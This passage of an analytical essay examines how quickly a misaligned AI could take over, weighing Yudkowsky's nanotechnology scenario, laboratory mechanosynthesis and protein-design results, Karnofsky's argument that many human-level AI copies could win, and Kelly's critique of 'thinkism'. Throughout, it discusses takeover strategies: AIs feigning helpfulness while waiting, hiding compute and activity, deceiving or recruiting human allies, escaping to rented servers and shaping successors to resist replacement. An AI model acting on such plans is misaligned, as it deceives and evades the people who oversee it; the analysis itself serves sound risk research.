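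Yudkowsky is therefore assuming a low accelerable fraction for work that goes through institutions and a very short residual time for an AI that avoids them. The two assumptions are compatible, since avoiding institutions is a form of plan substitution. An AI that ignores regulators doesn't have to wait for their approval, but it still has to wait for chemical reactions to finish and parcels to arrive. His example doesn't show how much of the time he calls bureaucratic was spent on steps that would remain without regulators, such as manufacturing doses and observing how people responded to them.

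The three seconds aren't an estimate of how long the AI would take to prepare. In the same comments, Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, while one able to hide everything would strike. He also imagines an AI secretly running a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet and experimenting there for an unstated period. Economic growth could continue at 5% throughout that period, whether it lasted a week or several years.

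*AGI Ruin* (2022) repeats the 2008 route in outline. The AI again orders proteins from commercial firms and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them, producing a first small factory that can build the real machinery. The machines then copy themselves, spread around the world unnoticed and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky adds that losing to such an AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying "within the same second".

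This version doesn't mention a week, and its only general statement about time is that events won't naturally happen on a timescale that makes it easy for people to react. *Contra EY*, a reply published a week or so later, notes that Yudkowsky gives no explicit timeline, but takes him to imply that AGI would destroy humanity too quickly for people to stop it. The phrase "within the same second" naturally suggests this, but it describes only the strike.

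With a timer, machines that spread around the world over a year could strike within the same second, just as machines that spread in a day could. Similarly, if ten thousand people spent a month setting alarm clocks to ring at the same moment, nobody listening could tell from the sound how long the setting had taken. If anything, a simultaneous strike takes longer to prepare than a staggered one, because it can't begin until the last machine is in place.

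Yudkowsky calls the plan his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone, meaning that the AI could do at least this well. He bases the claim on analyses of what nanotechnology could physically achieve. A lower limit on how well the finished machines would perform doesn't limit how long they would take to build. Yudkowsky also remarks that he hears fewer doubts about protein folding since the appearance of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The program's success doesn't shorten the plan, because the AI in the 2008 scenario already has that ability when the timed part begins.

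The preparation in Yudkowsky's scenario could take longer than a week and still lead to a sudden ending, but only if the risk of discovery is low enough. Suppose that somebody has a 1% chance of discovering the plan on any given day. A one-week preparation would then go unnoticed 93% of the time, a three-month preparation 40% of the time and a one-year preparation less than 3% of the time. If the daily chance were only one in ten thousand, even the one-year preparation would go unnoticed 96% of the time.

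That risk seems hardest to avoid in the laboratory steps. *Contra EY* points out that the AI depends on people to carry out its research in the physical world until it has built its own machinery. Each further order gives the laboratory's staff and the hired helper another chance to wonder what they are making. Yudkowsky similarly says in *AGI Ruin* that nobody would get a thousand failed attempts at a different plan, destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, because people would notice.

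## What laboratory work shows about the nanotechnology steps

In *AGI Ruin*, the attack comes from "diamondoid bacteria", self-copying machines built from a material about as stiff as diamond. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the computational physicist titotal (2023) investigated how close anyone had come to making them. He found that Yudkowsky had invented the phrase, but that it was based on a real line of research called diamondoid mechanosynthesis. In mechanosynthesis, a tool carries a few atoms to a chosen spot and pushes them into place, whereas ordinary chemistry mixes ingredients and lets molecules collide at random. Repeating the tool's steps many times would, in principle, build a diamond-like structure.

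### The planned nanofactory

Robert Freitas, whose calculation about blacking out the sky Yudkowsky and Soares cite, began working towards such a factory with Ralph Merkle in 2000. By 2010 the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* listed 25 participants at 13 institutions. They wanted a machine, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that could build diamond-like products with atomic precision from the same kind of parts it was made of.

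The Nanofactory Collaboration's plan had four steps: get mechanosynthesis to work, assemble complex structures under computer control, run the process in parallel on a huge scale, and build the factory. The group expected to finish the first three by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. When titotal checked in 2023, every publication he found on the group's list was theoretical or computational, and the group had not placed even a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Limited funding was part of the reason. The projection assumed ideal funding of $1 million to $5 million a year, but members' time and equipment were worth only about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010.

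In one paper that titotal examines, the group simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. A tool this small can't grip and release the carbon, so it has to bond to it and then break the bond. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the foundation and then ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the carbon bonded readily to the diamond, but when the tool pulled back, the carbon needed less energy to come away with it than to stay. A tool with a germanium tip failed to deposit its carbon in four runs out of five, and a silicon version failed every time.

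A later paper disputed this, arguing that the first analysis was too simple. In its more advanced simulation, the germanium tool deposited the carbon every time. That result seems unlikely to titotal, though he says he doesn't know enough about the method to judge it. Two careful theoretical analyses therefore put the same tool's success rate at 20% and at 100%, and somebody would have to build the tool to find out which was right.

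### Ten months on diamond

Only one experimental team joined the project. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had come to the group's attention as a critic. In a 2004 debate, he called even the most basic reaction in the group's scheme "practically near-impossible". According to a Nanofactory Collaboration press release (2008), he won a five-year, £1.53 million grant to attempt the first experiments, which began that October.

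Moriarty told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images. Without a clear image, the team could not have told whether an atom had landed on the surface. Much of the trouble came from the microscope's needle. When the needle's tip loses its shape during work on silicon, a voltage pulse or a push into the surface usually restores it. On diamond, the team had to move the needle to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. They gave up on diamond and switched to silicon, where they had much more success.

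Ten months is about 43 times as long as Yudkowsky's week. If even 1% of that time went on laboratory steps that thinking could not shorten, those steps would take three days. But a better planner might have skipped the ten months by starting with silicon. Moriarty's warning was already in print, so an AI that read the debate and weighed it correctly could have avoided diamond, though it could not have learned from that debate what would go wrong on silicon.

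In 2023 titotal described the research as "fairly dead", but it has since revived. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa used mechanical force to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues introduced the method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). Many tool molecules stand on a surface with the workpiece above them, the reverse of the usual arrangement. After one tool delivers its carbon, the operators move the workpiece to a fresh tool, so they don't have to keep repairing a single needle.

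The team succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts, depending on the structure. Their largest pattern contained nine pairs of carbon atoms, and they also joined pairs into chains of four atoms. They worked on silicon instead of diamond, at four degrees above absolute zero. A machine would need far more placements. If each placement succeeded 97% of the time, a run of 100 would finish without an error less than 5% of the time.

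Calculations differed in how well they predicted the results of these experiments. One, on small stand-in molecules, found that the carbon's bond to the tool was slightly stronger than its bond to the silicon. That gave no reason to expect the carbon to stay on the silicon, yet it nearly always did. Simulations of the whole movement correctly predicted the structure. Good theory can therefore get such a step right, but the researchers needed the experiment to confirm the prediction.

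Future Timeline (2026) quotes co-author Damian Allis as saying he had worked on the theory for more than 22 years before he could report these experiments. For this step at least, the theory seems to have been well ahead of the laboratory work for a long time, though more money might have shortened the gap.

### Sixty years in one week

Before these results, titotal guessed that nanofactories of Drexler's kind would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if they ever arrived. Reducing 60 years (about 3,130 weeks) to one week without changing the plan would require an accelerable fraction of at least 0.9997. Faster thinking would have to be able to shorten all but about 28 hours of every ten years on the critical path.

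That figure is a requirement of the scenario, not a measurement of nanotechnology research. The 60 years is a guess, and earlier guesses in this field have been far too short. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest. The 60 years also includes time when hardly anyone would be working on the problem, which a determined AI could remove without thinking any faster than a person. Even so, the requirement barely changes, since the fraction would still be 0.998 if 50 of the 60 years were idle.

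According to titotal, theory can't do nearly enough without experiments for the true fraction to be anywhere near that high. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for all but the smallest systems, so physicists use approximations, which need much more computing as the system grows. High-quality simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers. In the laboratory, people have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out what went wrong last time. As an example of what can go wrong, he describes an AI that can't tell that a careless colleague has been contaminating the samples.

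Thinking a million times faster than a person doesn't make a supercomputer run simulations any faster. This is easy to overlook because running a simulation looks like a kind of thinking. If the AI needed one two-week simulation, it would miss Yudkowsky's deadline before ordering anything. It could look for a quicker method, and machine learning already speeds up some of these calculations, but a new approximation would need checking against measurements too.

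### Giving up diamond, or giving up the week

In a November 2023 comment on titotal's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of a known way to build diamond. Engineered biology might work in place of diamond, and titotal largely agrees. Titotal gives diamond-like nanofactories at most a 10% chance of being possible, but thinks it more than 95% likely that some self-copying device more impressive than bacteria could exist.

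This is plan substitution, and it avoids Moriarty's difficulties with diamond but gives up some advantages of the original plan. A commenter, Muireall, pointed out that stiffness is supposed to let the machines place atoms reliably. Softer machines would work more like cells, in which each step succeeds only some of the time and other machinery has to repair and recycle the failures, so they might be no easier to design. The Nanofactory Collaboration accepts that factories made of DNA or other biological materials are possible, but says they couldn't make products approaching diamond's strength. Biological machines might still copy themselves fast enough for Yudkowsky's purposes, but the speeds Drexler calculated for stiff molecular arms wouldn't be evidence of how fast they could build.

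Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, dropped the one-week timeline and asked instead whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology in a few years or less. Doing 60 years' work in three years implies that the fraction faster thinking can shorten is only 0.95, and doing it in one year implies 0.983. He put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50%. He expected so many superintelligences to come up with good ideas easily, and was unsure whether experimental data or computing power would be the main constraint.

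According to titotal, if an AI working in secret relied on people in a laboratory, the work would go at human pace. To do without them, it would first need people to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that people would merely carry out the AIs' instructions, and that a specialised laboratory might take less than a year or perhaps a couple of years. But he was imagining a nation of obedient human helpers, not a single deceived assistant. He also admitted that his numbers were guesses and said that titotal's seemed to be as well. They disagree about whether the steps that faster thinking can't shorten would take more or less than a few years, but neither argues that they would take only a week.

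The 60-year guess doesn't directly contradict Yudkowsky's scenario. Titotal mainly considered how AI might speed up the research over the next decade or so, and he assumed there would be no intelligence explosion, whereas Yudkowsky's week begins after one. The guess therefore gives a figure for the human time in the formula but not for the AI's time. Titotal's remarks about samples, deliveries and equipment still apply.

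### After AlphaFold

The evidence supports the first part of Yudkowsky's route, which uses proteins, better than the rest. Since AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020, programs have largely been able to predict protein structures, which he reasonably counts in his favour. This success is weaker evidence that thought can replace experiments, because AlphaFold 2 was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

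Six years later, nobody has molecular nanotechnology. This doesn't refute the claim that it could follow within a week, because the claim is about an extremely fast, generally capable mind that wants nanotechnology and has just learned to design proteins. AlphaFold 2 isn't that kind of mind, the people who use it think at human speed, and few of them are trying to build the machines Yudkowsky describes.

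Six years is a rough minimum for how long people need to complete the rest of the route. Finishing in a week what takes people more than six years implies that the fraction of the work faster thinking can shorten is at least 0.997. Because so few people have been trying, the six years are little evidence of how hard the remaining steps are, but they suggest that protein folding was not the only obstacle.

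### Ordering proteins in 2026

AI systems can now also design new proteins, which the scenario requires. Most published tests involve binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target molecule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported evidence of binding to all five targets tested. The models designed the shapes, and specialised programs then supplied the sequences and helped choose which designs to test. A laboratory made 322 of the designs, and 35 (about 11%) bound their targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), gives the numbers of binders for the five targets as 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1.

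Anthropic's models did better by running specialised programs themselves. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave them 24 to 48 hours per campaign and no human help with design decisions. Of their 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, and the models found binders for 14 of 15 targets. Human researchers in early campaigns had to screen tens or hundreds of thousands of designs to find binders.

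Computing took up much of those 24 to 48 hours. The campaigns had budgets of $10,000 or $50,000 for rented chips, and a model that thought faster would still have had to wait for the computations to finish unless it could rent more chips.

Laboratories take days or weeks to return results. In *Meet the AIDD Agent*, the supplier GenScript advertises binding data in as little as four days after a customer submits a sequence, or seven to ten days for a package with more types of tests. BioPharma BoardRoom's *Diffuse Bio Expands DiffuseSandbox to Enable End-to-End Protein Binder Discovery in Weeks* (2026) reports a turnaround of one to two weeks for a service that includes design. *A rapid binder discovery workflow for engineering mini-protein degraders* (2025) reports verified binders for three targets within 26 days, using a different method based on viruses that infect bacteria.

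Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories that tested Anthropic's designs, describes a project in which an AI designs binders, waits a couple of weeks for results, learns that the binders also stick to the wrong molecule, and designs a better batch. Adaptyv says this would have taken a whole laboratory a year a few years ago and now takes a few weeks. If "a few weeks" means three, the project is about 17 times faster and the implied fraction is 0.94, far below 0.9997. The estimate may be generous because Adaptyv sells this service, and some of the saving comes from its robots rather than from faster thinking.

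### From a binder to a working machine

A single order of designs could now quite realistically yield a working simple binder, with no second attempt. If each design had an independent 11% chance of working, a batch of 20 would have a 90% chance of containing at least one success, and the laboratory could test all 20 at once. The Latent Labs Team's *Latent-X* (2025) reports success rates above 90% for small ring-shaped proteins on every target the team evaluated.

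Failures aren't independent, however, so a bigger batch helps less than this arithmetic suggests. In Anthropic's three main campaigns, 44% of the designs ranked in the top five for their target bound. If successes had been independent and equally likely for every target, about 94% of these groups of five would have contained at least one, but only 27 of 41 (66%) did. On one target, a bacterial protein, all 90 designs failed. The models' scores for those designs were only slightly lower than for targets where the models did well, so nobody could have predicted the failure from the scores.

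A batch can also fail for reasons unrelated to the designs. The molecules of a sixteenth target, which Anthropic chose, clumped together during the tests. Neither laboratory got a usable result from any of the 120 designs, and ordering more would not have helped.

A machine needs several parts that all work, so its odds of working fall as the number of parts grows. The table uses Anthropic's results to show how quickly, assuming that each part is as easy to design as a binder and succeeds independently of the others. In one column, the AI uses its top-ranked design for each part without testing it, and each part has a 49% chance of working. In the other, it tests a batch of designs for each part and keeps the best, and each batch has a 14 in 15 chance of containing a success.

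| Parts in the machine | All work, untested | All work, after testing a batch for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 93% |
| 3 | 12% | 81% |
| 10 | Less than 0.1% | 50% |
| 30 | Less than one in a billion | 13% |

A superintelligence would presumably design better proteins than these models do, which would improve the figures in both columns. For now, testing makes a very large difference, but the time it takes is already used up in the scenario. If results took four days and the courier took one, two days of the week would remain for mixing the parts and building every later generation of machinery.

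The parts of a molecular machine would also have to do much more than bind. They would have to fit together, move in the right order and respond to instructions. A standard binding test measures how strongly two molecules stick together, so the parts could pass it even if the machine didn't work. In drug development, Adaptyv expects each stage after binding to be harder than the last, starting with whether a protein stays stable and can be manufactured reliably, and then whether it has the intended effect in living cells.

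Parallel testing could still help, because the AI could try many complete versions of its first machine at once. But if only the first machine can build the second, the AI would have to test them one after the other. At four days of testing each, those two generations alone would take eight days.

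## The argument that human-level AIs could win by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes for the sake of argument that they want to do this and coordinate with each other. His blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) recaps Bostrom's case about superintelligence and then sets it aside. Karnofsky's own argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology or on minds faster than a person's.

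### From one training run to a workforce

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just finished training one can run a great many copies. He bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assuming that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second:

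10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

He rounds this to 300 million years of work, enough for several hundred million copies to run for about a year each. That many copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion.

The figures are an illustration from 2022 for a system that arrives around 2036. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Changing only that assumption to match hers would have cut the number of copies to about 32 million. He says that using all her central assumptions would give a higher total, because training would also take more computing power.

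The calculation measures only how much work the copies could do. The computers used for training could run 317 million copies at once if training took a year, or about 1.2 billion if it took 100 days. The post gives no speed factor, and its comparisons with human workers suggest that each copy thinks at about human speed. At that speed, a chain of reasoning that takes a person a year of 40-hour weeks would take a copy about three months, because the copy could work all 168 hours of the week. Adding more copies would not reduce that time further.

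The comparison with armies is less apt than the one with company staffs, because soldiers have bodies, vehicles and weapons, whereas the copies start with only the computers they run on. The company comparison is also limited, since Intel's employees need the company's factories to make chips.

### How many copies present chips could run

Chip production is already approaching the scale Karnofsky imagined. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Because the supply of fast memory limits AI chip production, they project memory shipments, convert these into a number of chips, and multiply by the number of agents per chip.

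*Economic impact of AI*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once using the most capable models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

These totals are for the whole world's production over three years, while Karnofsky's is for one developer. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It compared how much text OpenAI's models process with how much a person would need to do the same work, and counted only tasks the models could already do. Dividing OpenAI's estimated 10^25 operations a day by the number Karnofsky assumed each AI would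 need gives a lower figure of about 1.2 million. Both figures would be higher now. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents has been growing much faster than its raw computing power.

An agent that works around the clock doesn't necessarily do a person's job, and Li and Bye warn that the quality of agents' work varies. They also note that building data centres could delay the use of the new chips. The number of AIs can therefore grow only as fast as someone builds data centres to run them, unless each AI comes to need less hardware.

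### Where "quickly" replaces a duration

Karnofsky doesn't say how long a takeover would take. The only duration he gives for the AIs' activity is the year he uses to convert computing power into a number of workers. Elsewhere he uses words such as "quickly" and "explosive" instead of time estimates. The table lists the main examples, along with the steps that would determine the actual time.

| Claim in the post | Steps that take their own time |
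|---|---|
| AIs could defeat humanity by "quickly coming to rival" its population and resources | Making chips, building data centres and acquiring physical resources |
| The first developer "quickly starts running" hundreds of millions of copies | Few, because the computers already exist |
| Spending their earnings on hardware "could quickly lead to" billions of AIs | Earning the money, and making any chips that aren't already available |
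| Research on efficiency could bring "explosive growth" in their number | Test runs on computers |
| AIs could amass huge resources "quickly" | Selling to customers, waiting for investments to pay off, taking delivery |
| Rebels go from not fighting to fighting "pretty quickly" | Few, because the rebels already exist |

The claims about starting the first copies and making them more efficient are the most convincing, because neither step requires construction. The claims about resources are much less so. Karnofsky himself writes that it is "hard to say how quickly" the AIs could develop new technologies or make money by trading.

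He uses the comparison with rebels to answer the objection that people would see warning signs and stop the AIs in time. A revolution can break out within days, but its participants took decades to grow up. As with Yudkowsky's simultaneous strike, a sudden start is not evidence that the preparation was short.

### What extra copies can shorten in a factory build

In an appendix, Karnofsky describes how the AIs might protect themselves from being switched off. They would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories, do research, and build robots, drones and other military equipment. The factories are a good test of how much a large number of AIs could achieve, because most of the other equipment has to be made in a factory.

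Suppose that people would need 36 months to build a robot factory, with 12 months of design and planning followed by 24 months of construction, delivery, installation and testing. Four months of the planning must be done in sequence, and the other eight can be divided perfectly among workers. Hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level AI would reduce the eight months to almost nothing and, by working around the clock, cut the four months to about one. The factory would then take 25 months instead of 36, a compression of 1.4, and it would still take 24 months if thinking took no time.

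The copies could shorten some of the physical work by managing it better. They could check every drawing for errors before anyone poured concrete, find the supplier with the shortest queue and tell each worker what to do next. If this halved the 24 months, the factory would be ready in 13. The copies could not make concrete set sooner, and they would still have to wait for the factory's machines unless they found some already made. James Fodor makes a similar objection to the post, citing the long lead times of engineering projects.

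Numbers help more with the scale of construction than with its speed. The same copies could plan a thousand factories at once, and with enough builders and materials, all thousand could open in the 25th month, but none would open earlier. In *How fast could robot production scale up*, Denain and Rivière similarly argue that robot production would lag behind even if robots' abilities improved overnight, because software can spread almost instantly but factory workers have to make each robot from physical components.

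### Slow work that people have already done

In Karnofsky's main scenario, people do the building first, which avoids most of these delays. The company that develops human-level AI runs hundreds of millions of copies to do research and make money. Other companies adopt the technology because it is profitable. AIs begin to take part in high-level business decisions and perhaps to operate large numbers of cars, robots and military drones. They mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together.

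The length of this takeover depends on the starting date. If people need ten years to fill the economy with robots, a takeover that uses those robots comes at least ten years after the first human-level AI. But it could last only a few days from the moment the AIs stop cooperating, because the slow building is already done. This could happen even if no AI thinks faster than a human and faster thinking could have shortened almost none of the building work.

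The AIs need time without interference rather than speed, and concealment provides some of it. They might appear to be working for a company while using its servers for their own purposes. Human allies who had been deceived, threatened or won over with promises could own the headquarters on paper, making it harder for the authorities to recognise. These allies would still work at human speed. Karnofsky also thinks a headquarters could survive discovery if it had enough weapons and supporters to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

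A large population is harder to hide than a small one. If 300 million copies each had a one-in-a-billion chance per day of giving the plan away, the chance that at least one would do so would be 26% on any given day and 95% over ten days. Karnofsky expects "scattered incidents" in which people catch AIs misbehaving, but doesn't expect them to make the world stop using AI. That seems plausible, since an incident might look like an ordinary software fault. But copies of one system share the tendencies its training gave it, so researchers who understood one copy well could learn about all of them.

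Hiding the computers would also be difficult. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could fit in a relatively small space, perhaps underground. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, carries out about 10^15 operations a second and draws about 700 watts. By his estimate of the computing power each copy needs, 300 million copies would draw about 20 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but a site drawing even a tenth of that would be hard to disguise as an ordinary building. The AIs could avoid having to hide computers by staying on those that companies already run for them, but this again depends on people having built and deployed the machines.

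### When people have deployed few AIs

Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computing power. He describes this world with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In his scenario, a single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself and recruits a few human allies. They make money and rent more servers until the allies are running a huge number of AIs.

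| What the AIs need | Many AIs deployed | Few AIs deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | People already run AIs on them | They exist, but the AIs must rent them or break in |
| Money and allies | AIs already work throughout the economy | A few copies start with almost nothing |
| Robots and drones | People may already have put AIs in control of them | The AIs must build them or take over other people's |
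| Factories | AIs may already help to run them | People run them, so the AIs must gain control or build their own |

The AIs can still use chips that people have already built, so they don't have to make their own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so restricting only the leading developers would leave most of it unrestricted. But the AIs now have to gather everything else themselves, and Karnofsky doesn't say how long that would take.

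Growing from ten copies to 300 million takes 25 doublings. That would take about two years if the AIs doubled their computing power every month, or just under six months if they doubled it every week. The first doublings would be the easiest to hide, because a small company that rents a few more servers attracts little attention. Karnofsky suggests that the whole operation might look like a group of people running financial trading strategies. That disguise would be much less convincing by the last doublings. Running 300 million copies of a present-day frontier model would take more than all the hardware in Li and Bye's three-year projection. Running that many copies of the cheaper model would take about a sixth of that hardware.

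Better software could reduce this requirement considerably. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued and the savings came entirely from needing less hardware, each year would supply nearly four of the 25 doublings without any new chips. AIs that researched efficiency themselves might achieve more.

The AIs would then have a large workforce but still few machines. If they built their own robots and weapons, the plan would again have to wait for the factory and its 24 months of physical work. The post also allows for plan substitution, in which the AIs, instead of building an army, gain control of other people's equipment through its computers or develop a weapon that needs less construction. This might be much quicker, but that depends on what such a plan would require, which can't be determined from the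 number of AIs alone.

Karnofsky considers a world with few AIs "in many ways even more dangerous", partly because an escaped AI would have little competition for server space. He may be right that it could expand more easily, but it would have more to do before it could win, and more of that work would be steps that thinking cannot shorten.

### Karnofsky's later accounts

Karnofsky discusses speed in a later interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). He repeats that AIs no smarter than the most capable humans could take control if there were enough of them. But he also says that "too fast" is the central theme of his concerns. He wouldn't be very worried if AI spent a decade slightly below human ability, a decade around it and a decade slightly above, because people could adapt as they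 went along.

He expects the step from nearly human-level AI to systems that advance science very rapidly to take months or years, and he believes Yudkowsky expects it to happen faster. He also says that technologies people might imagine are thousands of years away could arrive within years or months of such AI. If 2,000 years of progress took two years, the implied fraction would be 0.999, and if it took six months, the fraction would be 0.99975. Cotra makes a milder claim of the same kind when she suggests that AI could turn decades of progress into months.

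Karnofsky expects such speed because of a feedback loop. AIs find ways to run on half the computing power, which doubles their number, and the larger population looks for the next improvement. He accepts that experiments and construction will slow progress in some fields, and expects the biggest jumps in the fields that depend on them least. He also suggests that automated factories could quickly build things like solar panels, but doesn't say how long the first factories would take to build.

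These estimates are for technological progress, not for a takeover. Rapid progress makes a takeover more likely to succeed because it gives people less time to notice a problem and respond. But the AIs wouldn't necessarily have to act quickly, and in Karnofsky's next account they act slowly.

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), recorded after he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky describes what he would do if he were an AI that wanted to take over but wasn't yet vastly superhuman. He would start by doing "absolutely nothing" except being helpful and honest. People would then put the AI in charge of more and more, and would rapidly improve AI themselves. By the time it acted, it would be writing everyone's code and everyone would trust it. He warns that everybody who tells such stories is "just making stuff up".

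This is the purest version of the argument from prior deployment, because people do nearly all the work and the AI has no reason to hurry. It also explains why Karnofsky now considers a biological weapon, an example from his 2022 post, one of the worst strategies for an AI. Unless the weapon did far more damage than any known pandemic, it would alarm people without giving the AI control, and they would trust AIs less or shut them down.

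The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that the AI can't wait indefinitely, because a newer model with different goals might replace it first. Karnofsky agrees, and suggests that the AI would try to make its successors more like itself. If people replaced their models once a year and the wait lasted ten years, the plan would have to survive ten replacements. Its chance of surviving all ten would be 11% if it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, and 60% if it had a 95% chance.

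He also thinks AIs at different companies would probably have trouble coordinating, and he is less definite than he was in 2022 about how dangerous human-level AIs would be. He says people would be in deep trouble if almost all AIs wanted to take over, especially if the AIs were far more capable than humans. But he thinks it may be possible to make takeover very hard or "basically impossible" while AIs are still around human level, and to get useful work out of them in the meantime.

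Large numbers of AIs would then help people as well. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, a few months with human-level AIs could yield "millions of person-years" of work, including research on making later systems safe. At the scale of the 2022 post, 300 million copies would do 25 million person-years of work in a month. As with the factory, how much safer that month made people would depend on how much of the research the copies could divide among themselves and how long the experiments took.

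## Engineering lead times and the reply that a better plan avoids them

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He argued against this belief in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium.

Kelly criticizes a timetable even shorter than Yudkowsky's week. In the version Kelly quotes, the AI orders its proteins within hours of appearing, and the courier delivers them two days later. He says "not much" would really happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared.

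His first reason is that thought can't supply missing data. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything published on the subject, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. His second reason is that experiments take time. A fast mind can't speed up a cell's metabolism, and researchers would have to check even a fast simulation against real cells, which live at their usual pace.

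Kelly puts the wait for results at "years, or months, or at least days", a range that includes most of the timescales in dispute. Ten experiments run in sequence would take a month if each took three days, but twenty years if each took two years. So his argument is strong against the claim that an AI could transform the world overnight, but much weaker against the claim that it could do so in a few months.

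Extending human life, his main example, is also unusually slow to study. It may take decades to learn whether a treatment adds ten years to people's lives, whereas engineers can often find out whether a machine works soon after building it. Most takeover plans look more like engineering than like research on ageing.

### Faster, smaller and fewer experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but lists four ways to speed them up. Researchers could run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, or choose the most useful ones.

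Shrinking an experiment can make it faster. *Think Twice* suggests that researchers could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall of a hundredth of a millimetre takes 1.4 thousandths of a second, which is over 2,000 times faster than the 3.4-second fall from the tower's height of about 56 metres. This helps only if the small experiment tests the same thing. Nobody can shrink a cell to make it grow faster without changing it in other ways. *Think Twice* proposes chemical networks that imitate a cell at higher speed, but researchers would still have to check those against real cells.

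One machine that *Think Twice* describes tests 1,536 compounds at once, but each round of tests takes as long as before.

Choosing better experiments could save more time than thinking faster. A more intelligent system might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one would learn from a thousand. If each experiment took a week and they had to run one after another, a thousand would take about 19 years and ten would take ten weeks. If all thousand could run at once, they would take only a week, so running fewer would save money but no time.

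*Think Twice* uses historical examples to argue that people overlook inventions already within their reach. Several ancient civilisations had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first well-documented flights took place in 1783. Lenses existed at least 2,700 years ago, long before microscopes. The balloon is the better example, because a useful microscope also needed clear glass and skilled grinding. But inventions that needed only an idea are easy to pick out in hindsight, and these examples don't show how many such inventions remain or whether any of them would help an AI take over.

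### What a lead time measures

James Fodor (2018) applies the objection to Bostrom in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*. He argues that an AI would need new technology to overpower humanity, and that faster computation would not speed up the necessary experiments and prototypes. The AI would also need computers, power supplies, raw materials and factories, which he expects to take many years or even decades to put in place. Better technology could shorten the building work, but only after somebody had built that technology with slower tools.

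Fodor adds that an AI couldn't ignore laws and permits until it was strong enough to defy governments, and that gaining that strength would take time. This is a good answer to the suggestion that an AI could avoid institutions, but it is incomplete, because an AI that broke the rules secretly would only need to go unnoticed.

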